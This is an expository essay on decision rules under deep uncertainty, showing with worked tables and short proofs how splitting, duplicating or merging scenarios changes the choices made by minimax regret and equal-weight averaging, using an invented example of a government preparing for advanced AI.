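# Splitting and merging AI scenarios: partition invariance in minimax regret and equal-weight averaging

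## Scenario tables, regret and equal-weight averages

Scenario analysis is a method for comparing strategies when nobody can assign reliable probabilities to the future. An analyst lists a few possible futures, scores every strategy in each of them, and applies a rule that picks a strategy based on the scores. Philosophers and economists study these rules as "decisions under ignorance". Planners apply them to dikes, electricity grids and, more recently, AI.

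Before applying a decision rule, an analyst has to divide the future into scenarios. "AI progress stalls" can be one row in the table, or it can be split into two, one for a shortage of chips and one for research methods that run dry. This choice can change the recommended strategy even though the world is the same. Equal-weight averaging gives every row the same weight, so a future that takes up two rows counts twice. Minimax regret compares strategies only by their largest shortfall, so a repeated row has no effect.

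### Why analysts list futures instead of weighing them

When the probabilities are agreed, the standard method is to multiply a strategy's score in each future by that future's probability, add up the results, and choose the strategy with the highest total. The difficulty is agreeing on the probabilities. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, an introduction from the American policy research organisation RAND, uses "deep uncertainty" for cases where experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, how a system works, what the probabilities are, or how to value the outcomes. For such cases, RAND advises looking at a wide range of plausible futures and seeking a policy that holds up across them, even if it is not the best for any single forecast.

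AI fits that description fairly well. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half the variation in a panel of experts' forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and about half from disagreement between experts. In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported forecasts of when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median date was 2030 among experts, 2037 among the general public and 2028 among superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events). By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expected that, if nobody deliberately slowed progress, a system that a company would rather keep than the best human researchers working without AI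 would arrive in 2027.

Past accuracy helps a little in choosing between these groups. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. This is a reason to lean towards the faster forecasts, but it doesn't determine how much probability a government should leave for a plateau.

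Disagreement among experts doesn't rule out using probabilities, since an analyst could average their numbers. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, writes for decision makers who would not find such an average credible, and points them to rules that look for an option that works reasonably well across all the listed possibilities. Climate economists have long disagreed about whether to use probabilities. Doss-Gollin (2026), in *Robustness & Deep Uncertainty*, a university lecture on these methods, describes both positions. One camp warns that whoever picks the probabilities in effect picks the policy, and the other replies that nobody can set priorities among risks without probabilities.

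### A table of three options and three scenarios

The running example is a government deciding how hard to prepare for advanced AI. Its *options*, which together form the *menu*, are heavy preparation now, light preparation, and staged preparation that grows as evidence comes in. The *scenarios*, which decision theorists call states of nature, are rapid AI progress, gradual progress and a plateau, and exactly one of them will happen. Each cell of the table holds a *payoff*, a number for how good the result is if the government chooses that option and that scenario happens. The payoffs are invented for illustration.

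| Option | Rapid progress | Gradual progress | Plateau |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heavy preparation | 60 | 50 | 20 |
| Light preparation | 0 | 60 | 80 |
| Staged preparation | 40 | 60 | 50 |

Both rules below add or subtract payoffs, so equal differences in payoff must be equally good or bad. For example, a drop from 60 to 40 must be as bad as a drop from 80 to 60.

Two officials who agree on every payoff in the table can still choose differently if they assign the scenarios different probabilities. Suppose the first gives rapid progress 80% and gradual progress and a plateau 10% each. Her expected payoffs are 55 for heavy preparation, 14 for light and 43 for staged, so she prepares heavily. The second gives rapid progress 10%, gradual progress 30% and a plateau 60%. His expected payoffs are 33, 66 and 52, so he prepares lightly.

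They also cannot settle the matter by eliminating options. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, call an option weakly dominated if some other option does at least as well in every scenario and better in at least one. Nearly everyone agrees that a decision maker should eliminate such options, but no option here is weakly dominated. Heavy preparation is the best response to rapid progress, light preparation is the best response to a plateau, and staged preparation beats heavy in two scenarios and light in the third.

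### The two rules at work

The *equal-weight average* gives each of n listed scenarios the weight 1/n and selects the option with the highest average payoff. With three scenarios each column gets a third:

- heavy preparation: (60 + 50 + 20) / 3 = 43.3
- light preparation: (0 + 60 + 80) / 3 = 46.7
- staged preparation: (40 + 60 + 50) / 3 = 50

Staged preparation has the best equal-weight average. As Doss-Gollin points out, this rule assumes that every scenario on the list is equally likely, although it may seem to avoid probabilities.

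The first step in *minimax regret* is to calculate each option's *regret* in each scenario. This is the best payoff that any option on the menu achieves in that scenario, minus the option's own payoff. The best payoffs in the three columns are 60, 60 and 80, which gives this second table.

| Option | Rapid progress | Gradual progress | Plateau | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heavy preparation | 0 | 10 | 60 | 60 |
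| Light preparation | 60 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Staged preparation | 20 | 0 | 30 | 30 |

The rule then selects the option whose largest regret is smallest. That is staged preparation again, at 30 against 60 and 60.

Rapid progress and the plateau are the *deciding scenarios*, the ones whose regrets determine the minimax-regret choice. If gradual progress is removed, the largest regrets are still 60, 60 and 30. The averages change to 40, 40 and 45, but staged preparation still has the highest.

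Some authors use "regret" in its psychological sense. In *Minimax regret with imperfect ex-post knowledge of the state* (Bonanno, 2021), the decision maker expects to feel bad on learning that another action would have turned out better, and chooses so as to limit that feeling. Manski treats regret as the difference between what a choice delivers and the best that was achievable. His reading is more natural for a government, and the arithmetic is the same under both.

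People sometimes confuse minimax regret with maximin, the rule that selects the option with the best worst payoff. Bonanno's example shows the difference. Depending on the scenario, the first action pays $10, $10 or $2, the second pays $1, $30 or $1, and the third pays $4, $18 or $7. Maximin selects the third, which never pays less than $4. Minimax regret selects the second, even though it pays only $1 in two of the scenarios, because its largest regret is $9, compared with $20 for the first and $12 for the third. Minimax regret limits missed opportunities, so a cautious chooser who uses it can end up with a rather bold option.

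Minimax regret differs from the equal-weight average because it judges each option by its largest regret instead of an average. Averaging regrets instead of payoffs would not change the equal-weight ranking. An option's average regret is the average of the best payoffs in each scenario (here 66.7) minus the option's own average payoff, so options with higher average payoffs always have lower average regrets. The government's average regrets are 23.3, 20 and 16.7, which rank the options in the same order as their average payoffs.

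The agreement on staged preparation doesn't mean much, because minimax regret and the equal-weight average can disagree even when the list of scenarios stays the same. Doss-Gollin compares three dike heights under low, medium and high sea-level rise. The net benefits, in millions of dollars, are 9, 2 and −6 for the low dike, 3, 4 and 1 for the medium one, and −2, 3 and 8 for the high one. The equal-weight average favours the high dike, at 3.0. Minimax regret favours the medium dike, whose largest regret is 7, compared with 11 for the high dike and 14 for the low one.

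### Where the rules come from

The statistician Leonard Savage proposed minimax regret in 1951 while reviewing a book by Abraham Wald, who had studied maximin. Dominitz and Manski recount that Savage thought it too pessimistic to consider only the worst cases. British energy planners now use the rule and call it least worst regret.

The equal-weight average is much older, and decision theorists also call it the Laplace rule, after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. It rests mainly on the principle that possibilities should get equal probability when nothing favours one over another, which *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature* (Gustafsson 2022) traces to a paper Laplace published in 1774. Laplace's *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation 1902) illustrates the idea with three urns, A, B and C, one full of black balls and two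 full of white. Someone who doesn't know which urn is which should give a probability of one third to drawing a black ball from urn C, and should raise it to one half on learning that urn A holds white balls.

Laplace did not give equal weights to just any list of cases, though. In the *Essay*, he corrects a mistake by the earlier mathematician d'Alembert about the chance of throwing heads at least once in two throws of a coin. Three of the four equally possible sequences contain a head, so the chance is 3/4. But a player who throws heads first need not throw again, so one can also count three cases: heads straight away, tails then heads, and tails then tails. D'Alembert treated these three as equally possible and got 2/3. Laplace points out that "heads straight away" covers two of the four sequences, so its probability is 1/2, while the other two cases have 1/4 each. The chance of at least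 one head is therefore 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4.

Laplace's repair uses *divided weights*, which behave as probabilities, so when a case is split, its parts share its old weight. It then makes no difference whether the player lists three cases or four. The repair works because everybody knows how a fair coin behaves. An analyst of AI strategy, by contrast, drew up a list of scenarios because there were no agreed weights to divide. Equal-weight averaging resets every scenario's weight to 1/n each time the list gets longer.

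### Splitting and merging

A list of scenarios can change without any new future entering it, and the ways in which it can change need separate names.

Two scenarios are *duplicates* if every option has the same payoff in both, even if they differ in other ways. For example, AI progress could plateau after a chip shortage or after research methods are exhausted. If heavy, light and staged preparation have payoffs of 20, 80 and 50 in both scenarios, the two are duplicates for this decision. They would stop being duplicates if the menu also included an option that helps only in a chip shortage, such as a public stockpile of chips.

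A *refinement* splits a scenario into variants in which at least one option has different payoffs. For example, light preparation might be worth 80 in one kind of plateau and 70 in the other. Most splits an analyst would make are probably refinements, since there is little reason to describe two futures separately if every option has the same payoff in both.

*Merging* replaces several scenarios with one whose payoffs are a weighted average of theirs. If the government merges gradual progress and the plateau into one "slow progress" scenario, with half the weight on each, the payoffs become 35 for heavy preparation, 70 for light and 55 for staged. These weights are a judgement about relative likelihood, so merging reintroduces some probability, whichever decision rule follows.

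A rule has *duplication invariance* if its choice stays the same when an analyst replaces a scenario with duplicates of itself. The mathematician John Milnor called this condition column duplication in *Games Against Nature* (1951). A rule has *partition invariance* if its choice stays the same however the analyst splits or merges scenarios. Partition invariance implies duplication invariance, but a rule whose choice is unaffected by exact duplicates could still choose differently when a scenario is split into variants that differ by a point or two.

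Neither property requires a rule to ignore what is on the list. Dominitz and Manski observe that the chosen action can vary markedly with the set of states the decision maker specifies, even when the options, the payoff function and the rule are held fixed. This is appropriate when the change adds a real possibility that everyone had overlooked, but harder to defend when the possibilities are the same and only their spacing has changed. In a made-up example from Doss-Gollin, a dike performs acceptably in 70% of a thousand sea-level scenarios spread evenly between 0 and 2 metres, but in 90% of them when they are crowded around the range from 0.3 to 0.7 metres.

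Gustafsson raises the worry that if the way of dividing the future is arbitrary, and the ranking of options depends on it, then the ranking is arbitrary too. AI strategy reports each have their own scenario sets, and two reports need not divide the future in the same way. One could answer that the number of scenarios carries some information, because a careful analyst lists more variants where more can happen.

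## What is proved about exact duplicates

It seems that it shouldn't matter whether the analyst lists the plateau scenario once or twice. Milnor's column duplication axiom requires that adding a copy of a scenario leave the whole ranking of the options unchanged. Milnor stated the axiom in a 1951 RAND memorandum, which was published in 1954.

According to the blog post *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty*, the economist Leonid Hurwicz published a similar set of conditions at the end of 1951 and cited a paper by Herman Chernoff as their source. Hurwicz and Kenneth Arrow later produced a tidier version in *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance* (1972, online 2011). Their version reverses the condition on duplicates, requiring that deleting a duplicate not change which options are best, as Denœux explains in *Decision-Making with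 Belief Functions* (2019).

### Why anyone would want this property

The usual argument against equal-weight averaging starts from complete ignorance. Someone who has no idea which of three scenarios will happen gives each one, including the plateau, a weight of 1/3. If she then lists the plateau twice, its weight rises to 1/2 even though she has learned nothing about AI, so she now has an opinion she can't justify. Congar and Merlin (2009), in *A Characterization of the Maximin Rule*, call duplication the hallmark axiom of the literature on complete ignorance. Gustafsson reports that the economist Ken Binmore considers the problem fatal for equal-weight averaging, but Gustafsson thinks the objection proves too much, since no rule can satisfy the duplication axiom together with four others that look just as reasonable.

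Not everyone cares about the axiom. The lecturer behind *Games Against Nature*, a set of slides from Delft University of Technology (2010), gives it no weight at all and favours the equal-weight average. (The same slides list column duplication among the "axioms all criteria obey", which is wrong, because the equal-weight average violates it.)

Repetition is sometimes evidence. Suppose a simulation draws 100 futures at random and 90 of them show the same kind of rapid progress. If the simulation is any good, the 90 copies are evidence about how likely rapid progress is, and a rule with duplication invariance ignores that evidence. The axiom is much more attractive when the number of copies reflects only how an analyst happened to write the list.

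### The proof for minimax regret

Let u(a, s) be the payoff of option a in scenario s, m(s) the best payoff on the menu in s, r(a, s) = m(s) − u(a, s) the regret of a in s, and R(a) the largest regret of a across all scenarios. Now suppose we add a scenario t that duplicates s.

1. Every option has the same payoff in t as in s, so the best payoff is also the same: m(t) = m(s).
2. Subtracting equal payoffs from equal best payoffs gives equal regrets: r(a, t) = r(a, s) for every option a.
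3. The new largest regret of a is the larger of R(a) and r(a, t). But r(a, t) equals r(a, s), which was already on the list of regrets and so cannot exceed R(a). The largest regret is still R(a).

This holds for every option, so the whole ranking stays the same, including ties. Repeating the argument extends the result to any number of copies of any number of scenarios, and reversing it shows that deleting duplicates also leaves the ranking unchanged. The result still holds if the government is willing to choose between two options at random, since each way of randomising is another row in the table.

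Step 1 requires the two scenarios to have identical payoffs for every option on the menu. Suppose the government could also build a public stockpile of chips, with a payoff of 120 if chips run short and 10 in every other scenario. Heavy, light and staged preparation each still have the same payoff in both plateaus, but the stockpile raises the best payoff only in the one with the chip shortage. With both plateaus on the list, the largest regrets are 100 for heavy preparation, 60 for light, 70 for staged and 70 for the stockpile, so minimax regret selects light preparation. If the analyst deletes the chip shortage because the three original options do equally well in both plateaus, the largest regret of staged preparation falls to 30 and minimax regret selects it instead.

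The blog post on Hurwicz states a stronger condition for pairs of options, called "coarse-graining invariance". If neither option's outcome differs between two scenarios, combining those scenarios should not change which option is better. Minimax regret can't guarantee this, because a third option can change the regrets of the other two.

### Why the equal-weight average fails

Duplicating one of n scenarios raises its weight in the equal-weight average from 1/n to 2/(n + 1) and lowers every other scenario's weight from 1/n to 1/(n + 1). Gustafsson gives a small example in which this reverses the ranking of the options.

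| Option | First scenario | Second scenario | Average | Average with the second scenario listed twice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First option | 8 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Second option | 1 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

Under equal-weight averaging, the first option wins by one point, but it loses by one point after the analyst splits the second scenario into two duplicates. Minimax regret selects the first option before and after the split, because its largest regret stays at 5 and the second option's stays at 7. Dividing the second scenario's original weight of 1/2 into 1/4 for each duplicate would also prevent the reversal, because the averages would stay at 5 and 4.

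Denœux gives the example of an investor choosing between company stocks under three economic scenarios. Stock A pays 49, 70 and 2, and stock B pays 22, 76 and 25. Equal-weight averaging favours B, which averages 41 against A's 40.3, and the other stocks have lower averages. Denœux then splits the first scenario according to whether there is life on Mars. The split doesn't affect any stock's payoffs, but it raises A's average to 42.5 and lowers B's to 36.25, so the investor switches to A. If the investor later learns that Mars is lifeless, one of the two copies drops out and the investor switches back to B. Minimax regret selects A throughout, though only narrowly, with a largest regret of 26 against 27.

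The equal-weight average doesn't change if every scenario has the same number of copies. The investor split only one scenario by whether there is life on Mars, but that question is just as open in the other two. Splitting all three would give six scenarios, with each economic scenario appearing twice, and the averages would return to 41 and 40.3. However, analysts rarely have a reason to split every scenario in the same way. Someone who knows a lot about chip supply will probably list several kinds of chip shortage and only one kind of everything else.

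### How many copies it takes

In the running example, staged preparation initially ranks first under both rules. The next table shows how the averages change when the analyst lists some scenarios more than once.

| List | Heavy | Light | Staged | Highest average | Minimax regret selects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each scenario once | 43.3 | 46.7 | 50 | Staged | Staged |
| Rapid progress twice | 47.5 | 35 | 47.5 | Heavy and staged tie | Staged |
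| Rapid progress three times | 50 | 28 | 46 | Heavy | Staged |
| Plateau twice | 37.5 | 55 | 50 | Light | Staged |

The largest regrets are 60, 60 and 30 in every row, but each of the three options has the best average in at least one row, although the payoffs and the possible futures never change.

A short formula gives the number of copies needed. Suppose option a has a higher average than option b, and the analyst then lists scenario s k times in total. Let g be b's advantage in s, meaning b's payoff there minus a's. Let L be a's total advantage in the other scenarios, which is the sum of a's payoff minus b's in each of them. Both averages divide by the same number of scenarios, so only the totals matter, and b's total minus a's total is k × g − L. Option b therefore overtakes a exactly when

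k × g > L.

If we compare heavy with staged preparation and duplicate rapid progress, g is 60 − 40 = 20. Staged preparation is ahead by 10 in gradual progress and by 30 in the plateau, so L is 40. Two copies produce a tie, and three put heavy preparation ahead. If we compare light with staged preparation and duplicate the plateau, g is 30 and L is 40 + 0 = 40, so two copies put light preparation ahead. In Gustafsson's example g is 5 and L is 7, and in Denœux's g is 27 and L is 29, so one extra copy reverses the ranking in both.

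If g is zero or negative, no number of copies will help b. In the running example, heavy preparation has a lower payoff than staged preparation under gradual progress, and light preparation has the same payoff as staged, so the government could list gradual progress a thousand times and staged preparation would still have the highest average. If g is positive, some number of copies is always enough. Any option with the single highest payoff in some scenario will therefore win if that scenario is listed often enough, because each option's average approaches its payoff there.

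Copying several scenarios gives an analyst even more freedom. The two officials who disagreed about probabilities could each reproduce their expected payoffs exactly with equal weights. The first, who gave rapid progress 80%, would list it eight times and the other scenarios once each. The second, who gave rapid progress 10%, gradual progress 30% and the plateau 60%, would list them one, three and six times. Copies can reproduce any probabilities that are positive fractions, so someone who controls the list can control the probabilities without stating them, and may well do so by accident.

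The ratio L/g measures how exposed a result is. It is 2 for rapid progress and about 1.3 for the plateau, so the recommendation of staged preparation is quite fragile. Each copy has less effect in a longer list (with 20 scenarios, one duplicate raises a scenario's weight from 5% to about 9.5%), but this helps little if the leading options are nearly tied.

### Which other rules ignore duplicates

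Planners have many rules besides these two. *Robustness Metrics* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2018) breaks each rule into three steps. The analyst first converts the payoffs, for example into regrets, then selects which scenarios to use, and finally combines the values for those scenarios into a score. Whether duplicates matter depends on the second and third steps.

| Rule | Ranks options by | Ignores duplicates? |
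| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimax regret | Largest regret | Yes |
| Maximin | Smallest payoff | Yes |
| Hurwicz | A fixed mix of smallest and largest payoff | Yes |
| Leximin | Smallest payoff, then second smallest, and so on | No |
| Equal-weight average | Average payoff | No |
| Average regret | Average regret | No |
| 90th-percentile regret | A regret close to the largest | No |
| Share of scenarios | How often the option is good enough | No |

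Duplicating a scenario doesn't change an option's score under maximin or Hurwicz's rule, because repeating a payoff changes neither the smallest nor the largest payoff on the list. Maximin uses only the smallest payoff. Hurwicz's rule scores each option as α × (smallest payoff) + (1 − α) × (largest payoff), where α is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses the decision maker's pessimism. With α at one half, heavy and light preparation each score 40 and staged preparation scores 50, however many copies of the plateau scenario are on the list.

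**Leximin** refines maximin by breaking ties on the second-smallest payoffs, then the third-smallest, and so on. Gustafsson notes that it violates the invariance. Suppose one option pays 10 in the first scenario and 50 in the second, while another pays 40 and 10. Both have a worst payoff of 10, so leximin compares 50 with 40 and selects the first option. If the analyst lists the first scenario twice, the first option's payoffs in ascending order are 10, 10 and 50, and the second option's are 10, 40 and 40. The second-smallest payoffs are now 10 and 40, so leximin selects the second option.

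The same tie-break makes minimax regret sensitive to duplicates. Suppose the government can choose only heavy or light preparation. The regrets are 0, 10 and 60 for heavy preparation and 60, 0 and 0 for light, so the two tie at a maximum of 60. An analyst who breaks the tie by the second-largest regret selects light preparation, because its second-largest regret is 0 and heavy preparation's is 10. If rapid progress is listed twice, light preparation has two regrets of 60, and the tie-break selects heavy preparation. Without the tie-break, minimax regret gives a tie on both lists.

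Average regret always ranks the options in the same order as average payoff, so both rankings reverse at the same number of copies. With three copies of rapid progress, the average regrets are 14 for heavy preparation, 36 for light and 18 for staged.

An option's **90th-percentile regret** is the smallest of its regrets that at least 90% of them do not exceed. An analyst might use it to stop a single extreme scenario from deciding the choice. McPhail and colleagues expect this rule and minimax regret to rank options very similarly when the options' relative performance is consistent across scenarios, because both use a single regret at or near the top of the range. The two rules can still respond differently when a scenario is duplicated. Suppose there are ten scenarios, and the first option has a regret of 50 in one of them and 0 in the other nine, while the second has a regret of 0 in that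 one scenario and 10 in the other nine. The 90th-percentile regrets are 0 and 10, which favours the first option. If the scenario where the first option does badly is listed twice, only nine of that option's eleven regrets are 0, which is 82%, so its 90th-percentile regret rises to 50, while the second option's stays at 10. (Software that interpolates between neighbouring values would start from 5 instead of 0, but the choice would still switch.) Minimax regret selects the second option on both lists.

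McPhail and colleagues call the share of scenarios in which an option is good enough **Starr's domain criterion**. If the government considers a payoff of 60 good enough, light preparation succeeds in two of the three scenarios, and each of the other two options succeeds in one. With three copies of rapid progress, heavy preparation succeeds in three of five scenarios and light preparation in two. Duplication doesn't affect an option that is good enough in every scenario, because its share is always 100%. Staged preparation is such an option if the threshold is 40.

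Starr's criterion originally measured the volume of the space of futures in which an option is good enough, but analysts often simplify it to a count of scenarios. The volume version handles duplicates better because splitting a region in two doesn't change its total volume. This amounts to dividing a scenario's weight among its duplicates. The analyst still has to choose how to measure volume, which is also a judgement about weights.

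McPhail and colleagues compare eleven rules, and only four are unaffected by duplicate scenarios: minimax regret, maximin, Hurwicz's rule and maximax, which uses only the largest payoff. Another rule, "undesirable deviations", measures regret against median performance and adds up the results for the worst half of the scenarios, so duplicating a scenario can change both the median and the sum. An AI strategy report could therefore contain a complete and correct table of regrets and still give a recommendation that depends on how many times it lists a plateau scenario. To rule this out, readers need to check how the analyst got from the regrets to the recommendation.

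An analyst who prefers averages could delete all duplicates and then average what remains. This combined rule has duplication invariance by construction. With two identical plateaus, it deletes one and selects staged preparation, which averages 50. But suppose the menu gains a badly designed chip stockpile, with a payoff of 30 in a chip shortage and 10 in every other scenario. Staged preparation beats the stockpile in every scenario, so nobody should choose it. Yet adding it means the two plateaus are no longer duplicates, so the analyst has to keep both, and light preparation now has the highest average, at 55 against 50. A one-point difference between the plateaus in any option's payoff would also keep both on the list.

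## Similar variants and merged scenarios

The proof for exact duplicates doesn't cover refinements, in which the variants' payoffs differ. The minimax regret choice stays the same if the differences are small enough, but larger differences can change it, and so can merging scenarios. Calculations below without a named source are original and use the invented payoffs for the government.

### How far the variants can differ

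Suppose an analyst replaces some of the scenarios with variants in which each payoff differs from the original by at most e. The best payoff in a scenario and an option's own payoff can each change by at most e, possibly in opposite directions, so the option's regret in that scenario changes by at most 2e. Its largest regret across the scenarios therefore also changes by at most 2e.

The choice can change when the leading option's largest regret rises and a rival's falls. Together these changes can close a gap of up to 4e, so the choice stays the same if the gap between the best two options is larger than 4e. In the government's table the gap is 30, so staged preparation remains the choice as long as e is below 7.5.

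The protection ends at 7.5 points. Suppose rapid progress is replaced by a variant in which heavy preparation has a payoff of 52.5 and light preparation 7.5, and the plateau by one in which light preparation has a payoff of 87.5 and staged preparation 42.5. Light and staged preparation then tie, each with a largest regret of 45, and slightly bigger changes of the same kind would put light ahead. A margin of 7.5 points is small when the payoffs are rough judgements on a scale from 0 to 80.

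Similar results have been published for both halves of this argument. *Protect the Decision, Not the Disaster* (2026), which covers where to build capacity and how much, uses the same doubling. If each design's cost changes at no more than a certain rate as the scenario changes, the difference between two designs' costs changes at no more than twice that rate. *Minimax regret and monotone optimality in multiple testing* (2026) proves that a statistical testing procedure meeting a strict optimality condition stays exactly optimal, after re-tuning, under all small enough disturbances.

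If the number of scenarios stays the same and each payoff changes by at most e, each option's equal-weight average also moves by at most e, so two options keep their ranking if their averages differ by more than 2e. No such margin protects the ranking when scenarios are added, since even an exact copy of an existing scenario (e = 0) can reverse it. This has some practical importance in climate science. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, describe how physical scientists, who have no consensus climate model, average the forecasts of several models. Scientists often call the simple average "model democracy", and it gives a research group that contributes two nearly identical models twice the weight of a group that contributes one.

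### Splitting the plateau in two

Suppose the government learns that a plateau could take two equally likely forms. Light preparation yields 120 in the first and 40 in the second, while heavy preparation still yields 20 in both and staged preparation still yields 50 in both. Light preparation's average payoff in a plateau is still 80, so the original table was an accurate summary, but the regrets are quite different.

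| Option | Rapid progress | Gradual progress | First plateau | Second plateau | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heavy preparation | 0 | 10 | 100 | 30 | 100 |
| Light preparation | 60 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 60 |
| Staged preparation | 20 | 0 | 70 | 0 | 70 |

Splitting the plateau switches the minimax regret choice from staged to light preparation. Staged preparation has a regret of 70 points in the first plateau, which averaging hid in the old table. Light preparation's largest regret comes from rapid progress, so the split doesn't change it.

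None of the largest regrets fell. In general, refining a scenario never lowers an option's largest regret. Suppose scenario s has variants s₁, s₂, … with weights w₁, w₂, … that sum to one, and that each option's payoff in s is the weighted average of its payoffs in the variants.

1. The best payoff in s belongs to some particular option. It is the average of that option's payoffs in the variants, and none of these can exceed the best payoff in the same variant. So m(s) is at most the weighted average of the m(sᵢ).
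2. Subtracting option a's payoff in s from the first quantity, and the average of its payoffs in the variants from the second, shows that r(a, s) is at most the weighted average of the r(a, sᵢ).
3. An average never exceeds its largest member, so at least one variant has a regret as large as r(a, s).

Replacing s with its variants can therefore raise an option's largest regret but can't lower it. By the same steps in reverse, merging variants can lower it but can't raise it.

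The increase has two causes. One is that someone who knew which plateau was coming could choose light preparation in the first and staged preparation in the second, averaging 85 instead of 80. Regret is measured against that person's result, so every option's average regret rises by five points. The other cause is that the rule uses the regret in the worse variant instead of the average, so staged preparation, with regrets of 70 and 0, is assigned 70 instead of 35.

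Merging two variants of a scenario can hide regret. In a small example, one option yields 100 in the first variant and 0 in the second, another yields 0 and 100, and a cautious third yields 50 in both. The cautious option has a regret of 50 in each variant. If an analyst merges the variants with equal weights, all three options yield 50, so the cautious one has no regret.

The proof also improves the 4e bound for refinements in the strict sense, where the original payoffs are averages of the variants' payoffs. No rival's largest regret can fall in that case, so a gap of more than 2e is enough. Staged preparation would then be safe up to an e of 15, but e is 40 in the example above.

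Regrets calculated from a short list of scenarios are likely to be too low. Splitting only the plateau scenario into many variants tends to raise the largest regrets of options that do badly in a plateau.

*A double oracle approach for minmax regret optimization problems with interval data* (2016) uses the inequality to compute a lower bound on minimax regret. It assigns weights to the scenarios, finds the option with the lowest expected regret under those weights, and uses that expected regret as the bound. With equal weights on the government's three scenarios, the bound is 16.7, while the actual minimax regret is 30.

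### Merging rapid and gradual progress

A government that wants a shorter table might merge rapid and gradual progress into one scenario of continued progress. If each gets half the weight, the merged scenario's payoffs are 55 for heavy preparation, 30 for light and 50 for staged.

| Option | Payoff, continued progress | Payoff, plateau | Largest regret | Equal-weight average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
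| Heavy preparation | 55 | 20 | 60 | 37.5 |
| Light preparation | 30 | 80 | 25 | 55 |
| Staged preparation | 50 | 50 | 30 | 50 |

Both rules now select light preparation. Its largest regret appears to have dropped from 60 to 25, but a government that prepares lightly and then faces rapid progress will still fall 60 points short.

The choice also depends on the weights inside the merged scenario. If rapid progress makes up 60% of continued progress, the merged payoffs are 56, 24 and 48, light preparation's largest regret is 32, and minimax regret again selects staged preparation. The switch happens at four sevenths, or about 57%. So a government that adopted minimax regret because its experts couldn't agree on probabilities would, after the merger, need them to agree on whether rapid progress's share is above or below 57%.

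*On Scenario Aggregation to Approximate Robust Optimization Problems* (Chassein and Goerigk, 2016) gives a more dramatic example. A traveller must choose a route through a network under four cost scenarios. The best route has a maximum regret of 1. When the scenarios are merged in pairs, the calculation selects a different route, whose maximum regret appears to be 1 but is 4 under the original scenarios.

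Chassein and Goerigk's repair calculates regret in a merged scenario by comparing each option's average payoff with the average of the best payoffs in the original scenarios, rather than with the best average payoff. This is the same as averaging the option's regrets. They prove that after merging equally weighted pairs in this way, the selected option's largest regret across the original scenarios is at most twice the smallest achievable. The bound holds because regrets are never negative, so neither regret in a pair can exceed their sum, which is twice their average.

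The government's corrected regrets in continued progress are 5, 30 and 10. With the plateau included, the largest regrets are 60, 30 and 30, so light and staged preparation tie. If the government chooses light preparation, its true largest regret is 60, twice the best achievable. The repair limits the damage from merging, but it doesn't make minimax regret partition invariant.

Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, propose something similar for planners. The planner names a few core scenarios, groups variants around each, and fixes or limits the probabilities only within each group. The rule then averages each option's regrets within a group, using the least favourable probabilities that the limits allow, and selects the option whose highest group average is lowest. If the two forms of plateau make up one group with equal probabilities, the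 average regrets in that group are 65, 5 and 35. The options' highest averages across all groups are 65, 60 and 35, so the rule again selects staged preparation.

This is an attractive compromise for someone who can say how likely a chip shortage is given a plateau but can't say how likely a plateau is. But the result depends on the grouping. Putting rapid and gradual progress in one group, with equal probabilities, brings back the tie between light and staged preparation.

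Merging similar scenarios does less harm than merging at random. Chassein and Goerigk tested this on 1,000 randomly generated route problems with 16 scenarios each, repeatedly halving the list by merging pairs. Pairing similar scenarios gave better routes at the intermediate stages than pairing neighbours on the list. Losses under both methods were far smaller than the theoretical worst case. They measured worst-case cost, so the results are only indirect evidence about regret.

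Sometimes deleting a scenario is safer than merging it. Fairbrother, Goerigk and Khosravi (2024), in *Problem-Driven Scenario Reduction and Scenario Approximation for Robust Optimization*, call a subset of scenarios "sufficient" if every option has the same worst-case cost in the subset as in the full list. Finding the smallest such subset is computationally hard in general, but one of their tests is easy to apply to a small table. A scenario can be deleted if some remaining scenario is at least as bad for every option.

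The same test works for regrets. In gradual progress the regrets are 10, 0 and 0, and in the plateau they are 60, 0 and 30, so the government can delete gradual progress without changing any option's largest regret. But averaging gradual progress into rapid progress changes the choice. An analyst who uses minimax regret and wants a shorter list should look for scenarios to delete before looking for any to merge. As with exact duplicates, the regrets have to be calculated from the full menu.

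### What divided weights do

The next table collects the results so far, with the figures for heavy, light and staged preparation in that order.

| List | Largest regrets | Minimax regret selects | Equal-weight averages | Equal-weight average selects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original three scenarios | 60, 60, 30 | Staged | 43.3, 46.7, 50 | Staged |
| Plateau listed twice | 60, 60, 30 | Staged | 37.5, 55, 50 | Light |
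| Plateau split into two forms | 100, 60, 70 | Light | 37.5, 55, 50 | Light |
| Rapid and gradual progress merged | 60, 25, 30 | Light | 37.5, 55, 50 | Light |

The equal-weight averages are identical in the last three rows because each of these changes gives the plateau half the total weight and rapid and gradual progress a quarter each. The averages moved away from 43.3, 46.7 and 50 only because the weights were reset, not because of anything about the futures or the payoffs.

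This can be avoided by dividing a scenario's weight among its variants and adding the weights of scenarios that are merged. The two forms of plateau then get a sixth each, and the merged scenario gets two thirds. The averages are 43.3, 46.7 and 50 in every row, and staged preparation always ranks first. Unlike minimax regret, averaging with weights assigned this way is partition invariant.

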